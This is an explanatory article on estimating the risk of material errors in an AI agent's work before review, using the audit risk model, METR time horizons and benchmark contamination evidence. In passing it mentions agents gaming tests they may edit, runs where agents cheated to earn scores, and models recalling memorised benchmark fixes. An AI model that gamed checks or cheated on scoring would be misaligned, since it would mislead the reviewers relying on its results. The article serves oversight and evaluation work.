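# Estimating how likely an AI agent's work is to contain a serious error before reviewing it

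## What does inherent risk mean for a task given to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software that runs it, that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents can finish work faster than the people who assigned it can check it, so reviewers have to choose what to examine closely. Auditors make a similar choice with a company's accounts. Before deciding how closely to examine an item, they estimate its inherent risk, which is how prone it is to serious error. Reviewers can try to make the same estimate for an agent's work.

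Suppose a reviewer has twenty finished agent tasks and time to check five properly. The tasks include reconciling supplier invoices, changing the code that calculates customer refunds, summarising contracts, tidying a mailing list and drafting a reply to a regulator. Four of the twenty contain a material error, meaning one large enough to change what a reasonable user of the work would decide. Even if her checks never miss an error, she will find only one of the four on average if she picks five tasks at random, and there is a 28% chance that she will find none. If a ranking put all four in the top five, she would find them all in the same amount of time.

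### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. Textbooks write it as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

ISA 200, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard on the overall objectives of an audit, sets out the model and its three component risks. ISA 315 (Revised 2019) restates inherent and control risk and covers how auditors should assess them. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes UK versions of both standards. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020) defines inherent risk as the susceptibility of an item to a material misstatement before considering any controls over it. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will fail to prevent such a misstatement or to detect and correct it in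 time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's examination will miss a misstatement that is still there.

For an agent's task, inherent risk is the chance and size of a material error in the work before accounting for any checks. Control risk is the chance that the checks built into the process miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the reviewer also misses it. Suppose the refund code has a 30% chance of containing a material error, the company's automated tests miss half of such errors, and the reviewer misses one in five of those that remain. The chance that a material error gets past both the tests and the reviewer is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 3%. This calculation is correct only if each miss rate is measured on the errors that reach that check. Errors that get past automated tests are probably harder to see than the average error, so a reviewer's usual miss rate may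 be too low for them.

The standards are vaguer than the formula. The FRC describes audit risk only as a function of its parts, and lets auditors express the assessment in percentages or in words. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives a good reason to be wary of the multiplication, which is that every input is a subjective judgment and changing one estimate can double or halve the answer. The article still recommends the equation as a way to think about how much evidence to collect. People who run agents may be able to make better estimates than auditors, because agents often repeat similar tasks and people can count how many went wrong.

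### What makes an item risky

ISA 315 (Revised 2019) gives auditors five inherent risk factors to consider. The table pairs each factor with the most similar feature of an agent's task. The standard was written for financial statements, so the right-hand column is an analogy, and whether those features predict an agent's failures needs to be tested.

| Factor | What an auditor looks for | Nearest feature of an agent's task |
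|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Many data sources, or many interrelated steps | Many tools, files or steps that depend on one another |
| Subjectivity | Several defensible methods with different results | Instructions that leave the goal or the standard of quality open |
| Change | New lines of business, new rules, new IT systems | An unfamiliar kind of task, or a new model or tool |
| Uncertainty | Figures that nobody can verify by direct observation | Missing facts that the agent has to guess |
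| Susceptibility to bias or fraud | A target to hit, and an opportunity to misstate | A test or score that the agent can satisfy without doing the work |

The factor in the last row needs the least adaptation to apply to AI agents. Auditors worry about a manager who is under pressure to reach a profit target and can choose the assumptions. An agent told to make all the tests pass, with permission to edit the tests, is in a comparable position. The FRC includes both unintentional loss of neutrality and deliberate manipulation under this factor, so a reviewer can use it without first deciding whether an agent intends anything.

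Task length has no direct counterpart among the standard's five inherent risk factors. The closest is an additional factor in its explanatory material, the volume of items to be processed or their lack of uniformity. The FRC also warns against judging complexity by size, since some small companies are complex and some large ones are less so. The same warning applies to agent tasks, because studies of agents usually measure length by how long a human expert would need, and four hours could mean 400 routine invoices or one very awkward contract.

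The factors help an auditor judge the likelihood and magnitude of a misstatement, which together place the item on what the standard calls the spectrum of inherent risk. In the FRC's example, theft makes a misstatement of a supermarket's cash quite likely, but the shops hold so little cash that it would rarely count as a significant risk. The IAASB's staff guide to the standard, *ISA 315 (Revised 2019), Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2022), notes that a low likelihood combined with a very high magnitude can still rank high. Similarly, work by an agent that can issue refunds may seldom contain errors and still deserve a place among the five tasks to check, while an agent that tidies a mailing list may well make mistakes that are very easy to fix.

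Auditors seem to like the factors but agree less on how to apply them. Paul (2023), in *Identifying and addressing risks of material misstatement*, wrote that the factors help audit teams understand why something is a risk, and he welcomed the spectrum as an alternative to rating risks low, medium or high. *Basis for Conclusions ASA 315* (2020), a paper by the staff of Australia's audit standard-setter, the AUASB, reports that Australian respondents to a draft of the standard wanted more detail on how to decide where a risk sits on the spectrum. The IAASB added explanatory material, but the final standard still leaves that decision to professional judgment. A reviewer who borrows the factors therefore gets a list of things to look for but has to find numerical estimates of risk elsewhere.

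### Where deficient output comes from

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026), written for the technical teams that build AI tools inside audit firms, divides the risk of deficient output into two parts.

System performance risk covers failures of the tool itself. The language model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself. Other components, such as a search engine or a document scanner, may fail. Components that work well on their own can also combine badly. A small early error may grow as later steps build on it, or the agent may drift from its goal as the software repeatedly compresses the original instructions to save space.

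Runtime input risk covers what people and data sources feed the system when it is used. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a set of controls one by one and then form an overall view, but does not ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. Even though the tool follows the instructions, it may overstate how well the controls work. In another example, the auditor uploads last year's memo, parts of which are no longer true.

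The split is useful to a reviewer because testing mostly covers one side of it, the system. Results from a thousand earlier runs (a run is one attempt by one agent at one task) describe the system fairly well, but a reviewer can't tell from them whether the instructions for a new task are ambiguous. The FRC makes the related point that central testing may give less confidence in tools whose users write their own prompts, and that more extensive review may be appropriate.

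Good test results can also reduce review. If a tool consistently produces high-quality output in testing and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that they may check less than they would if deficiencies were frequent. In one of its hypothetical cases, a firm uses a tool that summarises board minutes despite known imperfections, but the auditor must still read the minutes. The firm would have tolerated fewer deficiencies if nobody had to read them. In another case, a tool scores contracts for risk and no human reviews its output contract by contract, so the firm relies on test performance as a proxy for performance in real use. The guidance sets no error rate at which review may shrink, and leaves that to professional judgment too.

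Some failures fall outside both halves. An auditor may mistake an accurate summary of the lease terms in a set of contracts for a summary of everything in them. The FRC calls this misuse of output. It may do as much harm as an error by the agent, but the agent's work contains no error, so an estimate of the agent's inherent risk will not capture it.

### The agent's own checks

Agents do a lot of checking before anyone else sees their work. A coding agent writes a change, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. Some scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act) also have a second model criticise the draft. It is not obvious whether this checking lowers inherent risk or control risk.

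Under a strict reading of ISA 315, an AI system's checks on its own work fall under control risk, since auditors assess inherent risk before they consider any controls, including automated ones. The FRC's AI guidance leaves room for counting them under inherent risk instead. It says that where a system contains components that find and correct errors, the risk of errors building up between steps could count as a performance risk of those components, which makes the checking part of the system. But the same guidance recommends having one language model review another's work to mitigate risk, which sounds much more like a control.

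Older auditing standards required separate assessments of inherent and control risk only for accounting estimates. Elsewhere, auditors could combine the two if that suited their methods. The revised standard removed that option. According to a document on the FRC's website, separating the assessments could significantly improve how auditors assess risk. Australian respondents also supported the separation, but they objected that the draft used the phrase "risks of material misstatement" both before and after the two assessments, which the AUASB called confusing.

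The case for separating the risk that work contains an error from the risk that tests miss it also applies to agents, because the two risks call for different remedies. The person delegating error-prone work can split the task or write better instructions, but if the tests are weak, somebody has to improve them. However, hardly anyone can observe an agent's error rate before it checks its own work. Records describe the finished work, after any retries, and an agent without retries would be a different agent.

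Confusing the error rate before an agent's own tests with the rate after them can also make an estimate too low. Suppose an agent's first drafts contain a material error 40% of the time, and its tests lead it to fix half of them. The record of delivered work will show a 20% error rate. A reviewer who starts from that record and halves the rate again because the agent ran its tests will arrive at 10%, having counted the same tests twice.

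The simplest way to avoid this is to separate inherent risk from controls at hand-over, as the estimates in later sections do. Everything the agent and its scaffold do before delivering the work, including tests, retries and review by a second model, is part of the work, and its effect is included in inherent risk. A check counts as a control only if somebody else set it up, it runs on the delivered work, and the agent cannot alter or skip it. A company test suite that runs after submission qualifies. But if the agent could already run the same suite while working, passing it again after submission adds almost nothing and should get no extra credit.

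A control should also count only if someone has measured how well it works. The IAASB's staff explain that auditors who do not plan to test whether a control operates effectively set control risk at its maximum, so the risk of material misstatement equals the inherent risk. A reviewer who does not know how many agent errors her company's test suite catches should likewise assume that it catches none.

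This rule departs from the wording of ISA 315, and it means each estimate holds only for a specific combination of model and scaffold. If someone switches off the self-review step to save money, the old error rate no longer applies.

### Failed benchmarks and material errors

Much of the evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded in a set way. An agent can fail a benchmark task without making a material error, for example by saving a correct answer under the wrong file name, which a human client would fix in seconds. It can also pass and still deliver a material error, for instance if its refund code gives the right totals in every test but exposes customers' addresses in a log that no test inspects. Benchmarks are especially likely to miss omissions, because whoever designs the grading has to anticipate what the work should include.

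Benchmark failures also differ in how visible they are. When an agent crashes or gives up, nobody will mistake the result for finished work, and the reviewer loses little more than time. The errors that matter most to the reviewer are in work that looks complete. A 30% failure rate on a benchmark could therefore overstate or understate the rate of material error on similar real tasks, and most pass-or-fail scores don't measure how large the errors were.

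### Measuring whether an estimate is accurate

Suppose someone, or the agent itself, states a probability of success for five of the twenty tasks, and careful checking later shows which of the five had no material error. The figures are invented.

| Task | Stated chance of success | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reconciliation | 95% | Success | 0.0025 |
| Refund code | 90% | Failure | 0.8100 |
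| Contract summary | 80% | Success | 0.0400 |
| Mailing list | 70% | Success | 0.0900 |
| Reply to regulator | 60% | Failure | 0.3600 |

Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims of 80% come true 80% of the time. Here the average claim is 79% but only 60% of the tasks succeeded, so the forecasts are overconfident. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It groups forecasts of similar probability into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average claim and the success rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. With the top three forecasts in one bin and the bottom two in another, the gaps are about 22 and 15 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is 0.19. In small samples, the result depends heavily on the choice of bins. With each forecast in its own bin, the same data give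 0.41.

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank successes above failures, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With three successes and two failures, there are six pairs to compare. The success has the higher score in four pairs but not in the other two, which both involve the refund code, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

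The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. These five forecasts score 0.26. Giving all five tasks a 60% chance, their actual success rate, would have scored 0.24 without distinguishing between them. Subtracting 20 percentage points from each forecast leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but lowers the Brier score to 0.22 and the calibration error, with the same two groups, to 0.03.

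A reviewer who can check only five of twenty tasks needs discrimination to choose the right five. To know whether five is enough, she also needs calibration, because the answer depends on how many errors the other fifteen probably contain. None of these measures accounts for the size of an error. A reviewer who could check only two of the tasks in the table and chose them by the stated probabilities would check the regulator's letter and the mailing list, and the faulty refund code would go out to customers.

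## How well does the length of a task predict failure?

Agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this tendency. It defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. A reviewer who knows an agent's horizon and can guess how long a task would take a person can estimate the failure rate before anyone looks at the work.

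### How METR measures a time horizon

The original suite had 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and greatly speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours.

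METR hired professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable times.

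Each agent then attempted every task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated with new results, describes the same procedure with six runs per task. METR staff also look for runs in which the agent earned its score by cheating, and rescore them where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, using the logarithm of human time. The curve is

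S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a horizon (h) of 10 hours and a β of 0.6 can be expected to fail about 28% of two-hour tasks, because (2/10)^0.6 is about 0.38 and its chance of success is 1/1.38, or 72%. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about one hour, so it can be expected to fail one in five tasks that take a person an hour.

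Task length predicts failure well when the tasks vary widely in length. Kwa and colleagues tested models on tasks that take humans between one second and 30 hours, and found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates, averaged across models. But almost any measure of difficulty would separate the shortest of these tasks from the longest.

A reviewer's queue usually covers a much narrower range of task lengths than METR's suite. Suppose she has ten one-hour tasks and ten four-hour tasks from the agent in the example, and the curve is exactly right. She should expect 2.0 failures among the short tasks and 3.7 among the long ones. If she checks five of the long tasks, she will find 1.8 failures on average, compared with 1.4 if she picks five of the twenty at random. She could use the curve to predict the number of failures in the queue fairly accurately,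 but with an AUROC of only 0.60 it would not help her much in finding them.

### The latest horizons

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so figures published for those models before then are too high.

After the correction, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of them are guesses. After an expansion in January 2026, the suite had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, but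 METR had timed people on only five of them.

The next leading model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was nearly beyond the suite's range. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for it, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. When METR added the model to its page in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

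METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon measured six months ago on an older model is a poor guide to the current model's horizon.

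An agent with a long horizon can still fail at short tasks. If its horizon is 40 hours and β, the slope of the curve, is still 0.6, it will fail about 14% of two-hour tasks. With a β of 1, it would fail about 5%. For people who delegate tasks of an hour or two, the slope, which news reports rarely mention, can matter as much as the horizon.

The choice of statistical method also changes the horizon more than it changes the estimate for a two-hour task. METR reanalysed the Opus 4.6 results in several reasonable ways, including other curves, a single slope for all models, a correction for noise in the human times and the removal of publicly available tasks. The 50% horizon ranged from about 5 to 12 hours, while the implied failure rate on a two-hour task ranged from a little under 20% to about 31%. METR has many more short and medium tasks than very long ones, so the data constrain the curve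 better at two hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these methods, and reanalysing the same tasks cannot remove that uncertainty.

### Why a 50% horizon is not a coin toss

An agent that succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks might have an even chance at each one, or it might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to run the agent on the same tasks several times.

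METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The same pattern holds across METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, a model either succeeded at the task every time or failed every time. Some such sets are inevitable, because the suite includes tasks that are trivial or hopeless for a given model. But if runs were independent, only about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

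The 28% failure rate in the worked example therefore comes mostly from two-hour tasks that the agent can't do, and less from bad luck on particular runs. Suppose an agent's tasks split into thirds as GPT-5's did, and it has an even chance on each task in the mixed third. The chance that it will succeed on a second attempt at a task is only one in six if it failed the first time, compared with five in six if it succeeded. So running a failed task again without changing anything is usually a poor remedy, while a careful check of one run is good evidence about further runs of exactly the same task.

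Factors other than length also affect whether an agent can do a task. Kwa and colleagues noted that tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for models. Some of that variation comes from features such as a changing environment or missing feedback. METR combines these features into a "messiness" score, and agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

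Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why longer tasks fail more often. Suppose every minute of human work in a task carries the same small chance of a mistake that ruins the whole task. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive substance, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

One simple model assumes that an agent's hazard, its risk of failing in the next moment given that it hasn't failed so far, is constant throughout a task. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks should succeed at 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks that all have to go right, and that agents might be bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

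With the same ten-hour horizon, the two models give very different estimates. The logistic column uses a β of 0.6.

| Time a person needs | Failure rate, logistic curve | Failure rate, half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 20% | 7% |
| 2 hours | 28% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 24% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 70% | 94% |

Ord compared the two curves for six agents, using data from early 2025, and judged that they fitted about equally well. The half-life model has one fewer parameter, and it implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, and Ord considered that difference within the margin of error. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about a tenth, so a reviewer who applied the half-life model to a recent agent could underestimate the risk in short tasks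 by half or more.

Part of that gap may come from the fitting method, because a logistic curve shifts a lot when a capable model fails a very easy task. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the refitted one is still shorter than that, so occasional failures on easy tasks do not fully explain the gap.

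By early 2026, opinion had moved towards a declining hazard. Zhao reports that Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to rise or fall with length, and found that it declined for the leading models and more steeply for people. Ord then abandoned his earlier hypothesis and concluded that hazard rates systematically decline as a task goes on. If that were true within individual tasks, a reviewer could concentrate on the early steps, because an agent that had got through the first few hours' worth of a long task would be unlikely to go wrong later.

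Zhao argued in a November 2026 paper that a horizon curve can't support that conclusion, because it compares different tasks of different lengths rather than following one task from start to finish. If half of all tasks were easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half were hard, with a half-life of one hour, the risk of failure on the combined curve would appear to fall from 25% in the first hour to less than 1% in the eleventh, even though the risk within each task stayed constant. Agents would hardly ever complete the hard tasks that are ten hours long, so almost all the successes at that length would come from easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

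Zhao proved that any logistic horizon curve with a β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The proof extends to a model in which each task has its own level of hazard and a number k describes how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Any k greater than or equal to β can produce exactly the same curve. A β of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard, and running more tasks once each would not show which is correct.

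Repeated runs can determine k within Zhao's model, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ from one another. The chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. In the worked example, one run at a two-hour task succeeds 72% of the time whatever k is, but two runs both succeed 57% of the time if k is 0.6, 63% if k is 1 and 68% if k is 2.

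Zhao then applied the method to METR's public data and found no evidence of a declining hazard in any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five leading models suggested a rising hazard. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, since runs in the same batch might agree because of shared technical faults. The evidence was weaker in the newer release. Three of the five leading models with enough data to compare across batches still showed a rising hazard, but when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten leading models clearly did.

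These findings depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Runs of the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account, and the spread of difficulty must not change with length. Interpreting k as how the risk of failure changes during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Without that last assumption, a k above 1 might only mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent. Zhao recommends experiments that run the same task at several lengths. Horizon data alone don't give a reviewer good reason to check either the start or the end of a long run more carefully than the other.

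### How far horizons carry over to real work

METR's main horizons come from software tasks, so they may not apply to work such as contract summaries or letters. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An agent might have a horizon of many hours for debugging but only a few minutes for a task that depends on spatial reasoning. The formula still works for a new domain, but h and β have to come from tasks in that domain.

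Automatic scoring also probably makes METR's time horizon too optimistic for a reviewer who cares about material errors, even in software. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an algorithm scored it.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models can complete software tasks that take a person days, so a short task that needs judgment could easily be riskier than a long one with a checkable answer.

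Results from an actual workplace are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two ranked highest on its own AI capability index. Work can fall short of that standard without containing a material error, but the result suggests that a reviewer outside software should treat a failure rate from METR's curve as a minimum until she has her own results. She can get them by recording how long each task would take a person, before the agent starts, and later comparing the failure rates of short and long tasks.

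### Estimating how long a task would take a person

To use the curve, a reviewer needs to estimate how long the task would take a person, and that depends on who the person is. The people in METR's studies were skilled but new to the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An experienced colleague may be far quicker. In a small set of real changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Agents did about as well on these changes as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

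A reviewer who relies on a time estimate from someone who already knows the code can underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the maintainer of the refund code says a change would take him 20 minutes. For the agent in the worked example, that implies a failure rate of about 11%. If a contractor would need 5 to 18 times as long, the task length to use is between 100 minutes and six hours, which implies a failure rate between 25% and 42%. It is better to ask the maintainer how long the change would take a competent freelancer who had to read the code first.

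Old timesheets can help if they record similar jobs by people new to the work. Several timings are better than one, and the reviewer should combine them with a geometric mean, as METR does. The margin of error will still be wide. METR calculated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If a reviewer guesses two hours and the true length could be from 30 minutes to eight hours, the failure rate in the example could be from 14% to 47%.

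The human completion times used to calculate the horizon have similar problems. METR uses only successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The same analysis found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a ten-hour horizon, that would put the failure rate on a two-hour task between about 19% and 39%. Such errors affect the trend in horizons over time much less, but a reviewer who wants an absolute failure rate cannot avoid them.

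Some jobs are long only because they contain many separate items. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, reconciling 400 invoices is a task of a few minutes repeated 400 times, so the reviewer should estimate the risk for one invoice and then account for the number of invoices separately. If each invoice had an independent 1% chance of a material error, the chance of at least one error would be 98%, even though she would expect only four errors. A contract whose clauses all affect one another can't be divided in this way, so its full length counts.

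Researchers can also estimate human time from the performance of AI models. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses item response theory, a statistical method that infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it. On METR's tasks, this difficulty closely followed the logarithm of human time, with a straight line explaining 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). The method then converted difficulty into human time for other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems with recorded human solving times, its estimates were more accurate than estimates from simple success rates or from asking a language model.

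*BRIDGE* is more useful for building benchmarks than for reviewing a single piece of work. It needs results from several models on the same task, and a reviewer who had those could estimate the failure rate directly, without converting it into hours and back. Asking a language model how long a task would take a person is much easier, but given how this method compared with BRIDGE, a reviewer should first try it on a few past jobs whose human times she knows.

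The agent's running time cannot replace any of these estimates. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less. Their speed also depends on the scaffold and on the company hosting the model, and running the same agent on faster computers would not make its work less likely to be wrong. If an agent takes ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours, the formula's input is still two hours.

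## Is an agent more likely to fail at a task unlike those it was trained on?

Agents usually do worse at tasks that are less like their model's training data, even when the tasks would take a person the same amount of time. In most of the comparisons below, agents fail at unfamiliar tasks more often, by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points. But unfamiliar tasks are often harder for other reasons too, and few studies separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of unfamiliarity.

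Some tasks are new because they involve material from after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. An agent that connects the refund code to a payment library updated last month may write commands that work only in the old version. Other material may be old but never public, like a company's code or its rules for approving invoices, so the agent has to find the rules or guess them. A task can also look familiar but differ in one condition. Most shops refund the full price, so if this one deducts a fee for opened goods, an agent may still write code that refunds the full price. That error is probably the hardest to notice, because the code runs and looks like ordinary refund code.

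An agent can look more reliable than it is when it is tested on familiar tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination as exposure to evaluation material before testing. Suppose an agent fails 40% of the tasks it has to work out, but because of contamination it remembers the answers to 30% of a benchmark's tasks. It will then fail only 28% of the benchmark's tasks. A reviewer who applies that rate to twenty private tasks will expect five or six failures when she should expect eight.

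### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, was for a time the standard test of coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. Professional developers had screened every task, but the reports and fixes were public, so they could end up in training data.

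On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Its announcement, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), gave two reasons, one of which was faulty grading. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name the bug report never mentioned.

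The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix from the task's ID alone. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts reveal each bug report piece by piece and compare the model's answers with the hidden solution. Every model they tested showed clear signs of remembering more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled details of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

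Memory of training data is especially useful when the grading is faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1. An agent without that knowledge could write equally good code and fail the tests.

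The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are seriously flawed. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists a score of 95% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model passed at least 57 of the flawed ones, because it had memorized the hidden requirements or guessed them. A reviewer can't assume that the model's failure rate on her company's own bugs is also 5%.

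### Public and private tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects and 276 private ones from 18 codebases that Scale bought from startups. The public projects have licences that discourage companies from training on their code. In both sets, the agent gets a detailed description of what the tests require and has to make a substantial change to the code.

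The table shows the share of tasks that each of six models solved. The first three rows come from Deng and colleagues, and the last three come from Morph's September 2026 copy of Scale's leaderboards.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
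| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

All six models did worse on the private tasks, although the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the gap for Opus 4.6. The comparison is fair only if both runs had similar limits on steps and cost. Morph also lists a public score of 42.7% for Sonnet 4, from a run with many more steps and no cap on cost. Comparing that score with the private score of 9.1% suggests a drop of 34 points, four times the gap in the table.

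These results can't show whether novelty or difficulty caused the gap. Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, treats the private scores as a more realistic measure of how well agents generalise to unseen code. Deng and colleagues put more weight on how hard company codebases are to navigate. Even among the public projects, there were some where every model failed more than 90% of the time and others where some models solved over half the tasks. A different mix of projects could therefore produce a gap of this size even if novelty had no effect.

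Scale also has 858 unreleased tasks, which it chose from other open-source projects to resemble the public set. Comparing scores on the unreleased and released tasks would be a better test of contamination, but Scale does not plan to put the results on its public leaderboards.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The audit did not cover the private tasks, so a difference in task quality could also explain part of the gap. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

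The cause matters less to a reviewer who only wants a failure rate. If her company's code is private, the private column is the better starting point. But the cause could affect how to reduce failures. Better documentation might help if the agent is unfamiliar with the code, while splitting up the task might help more if the code is difficult.

### Tasks from after the training cutoff

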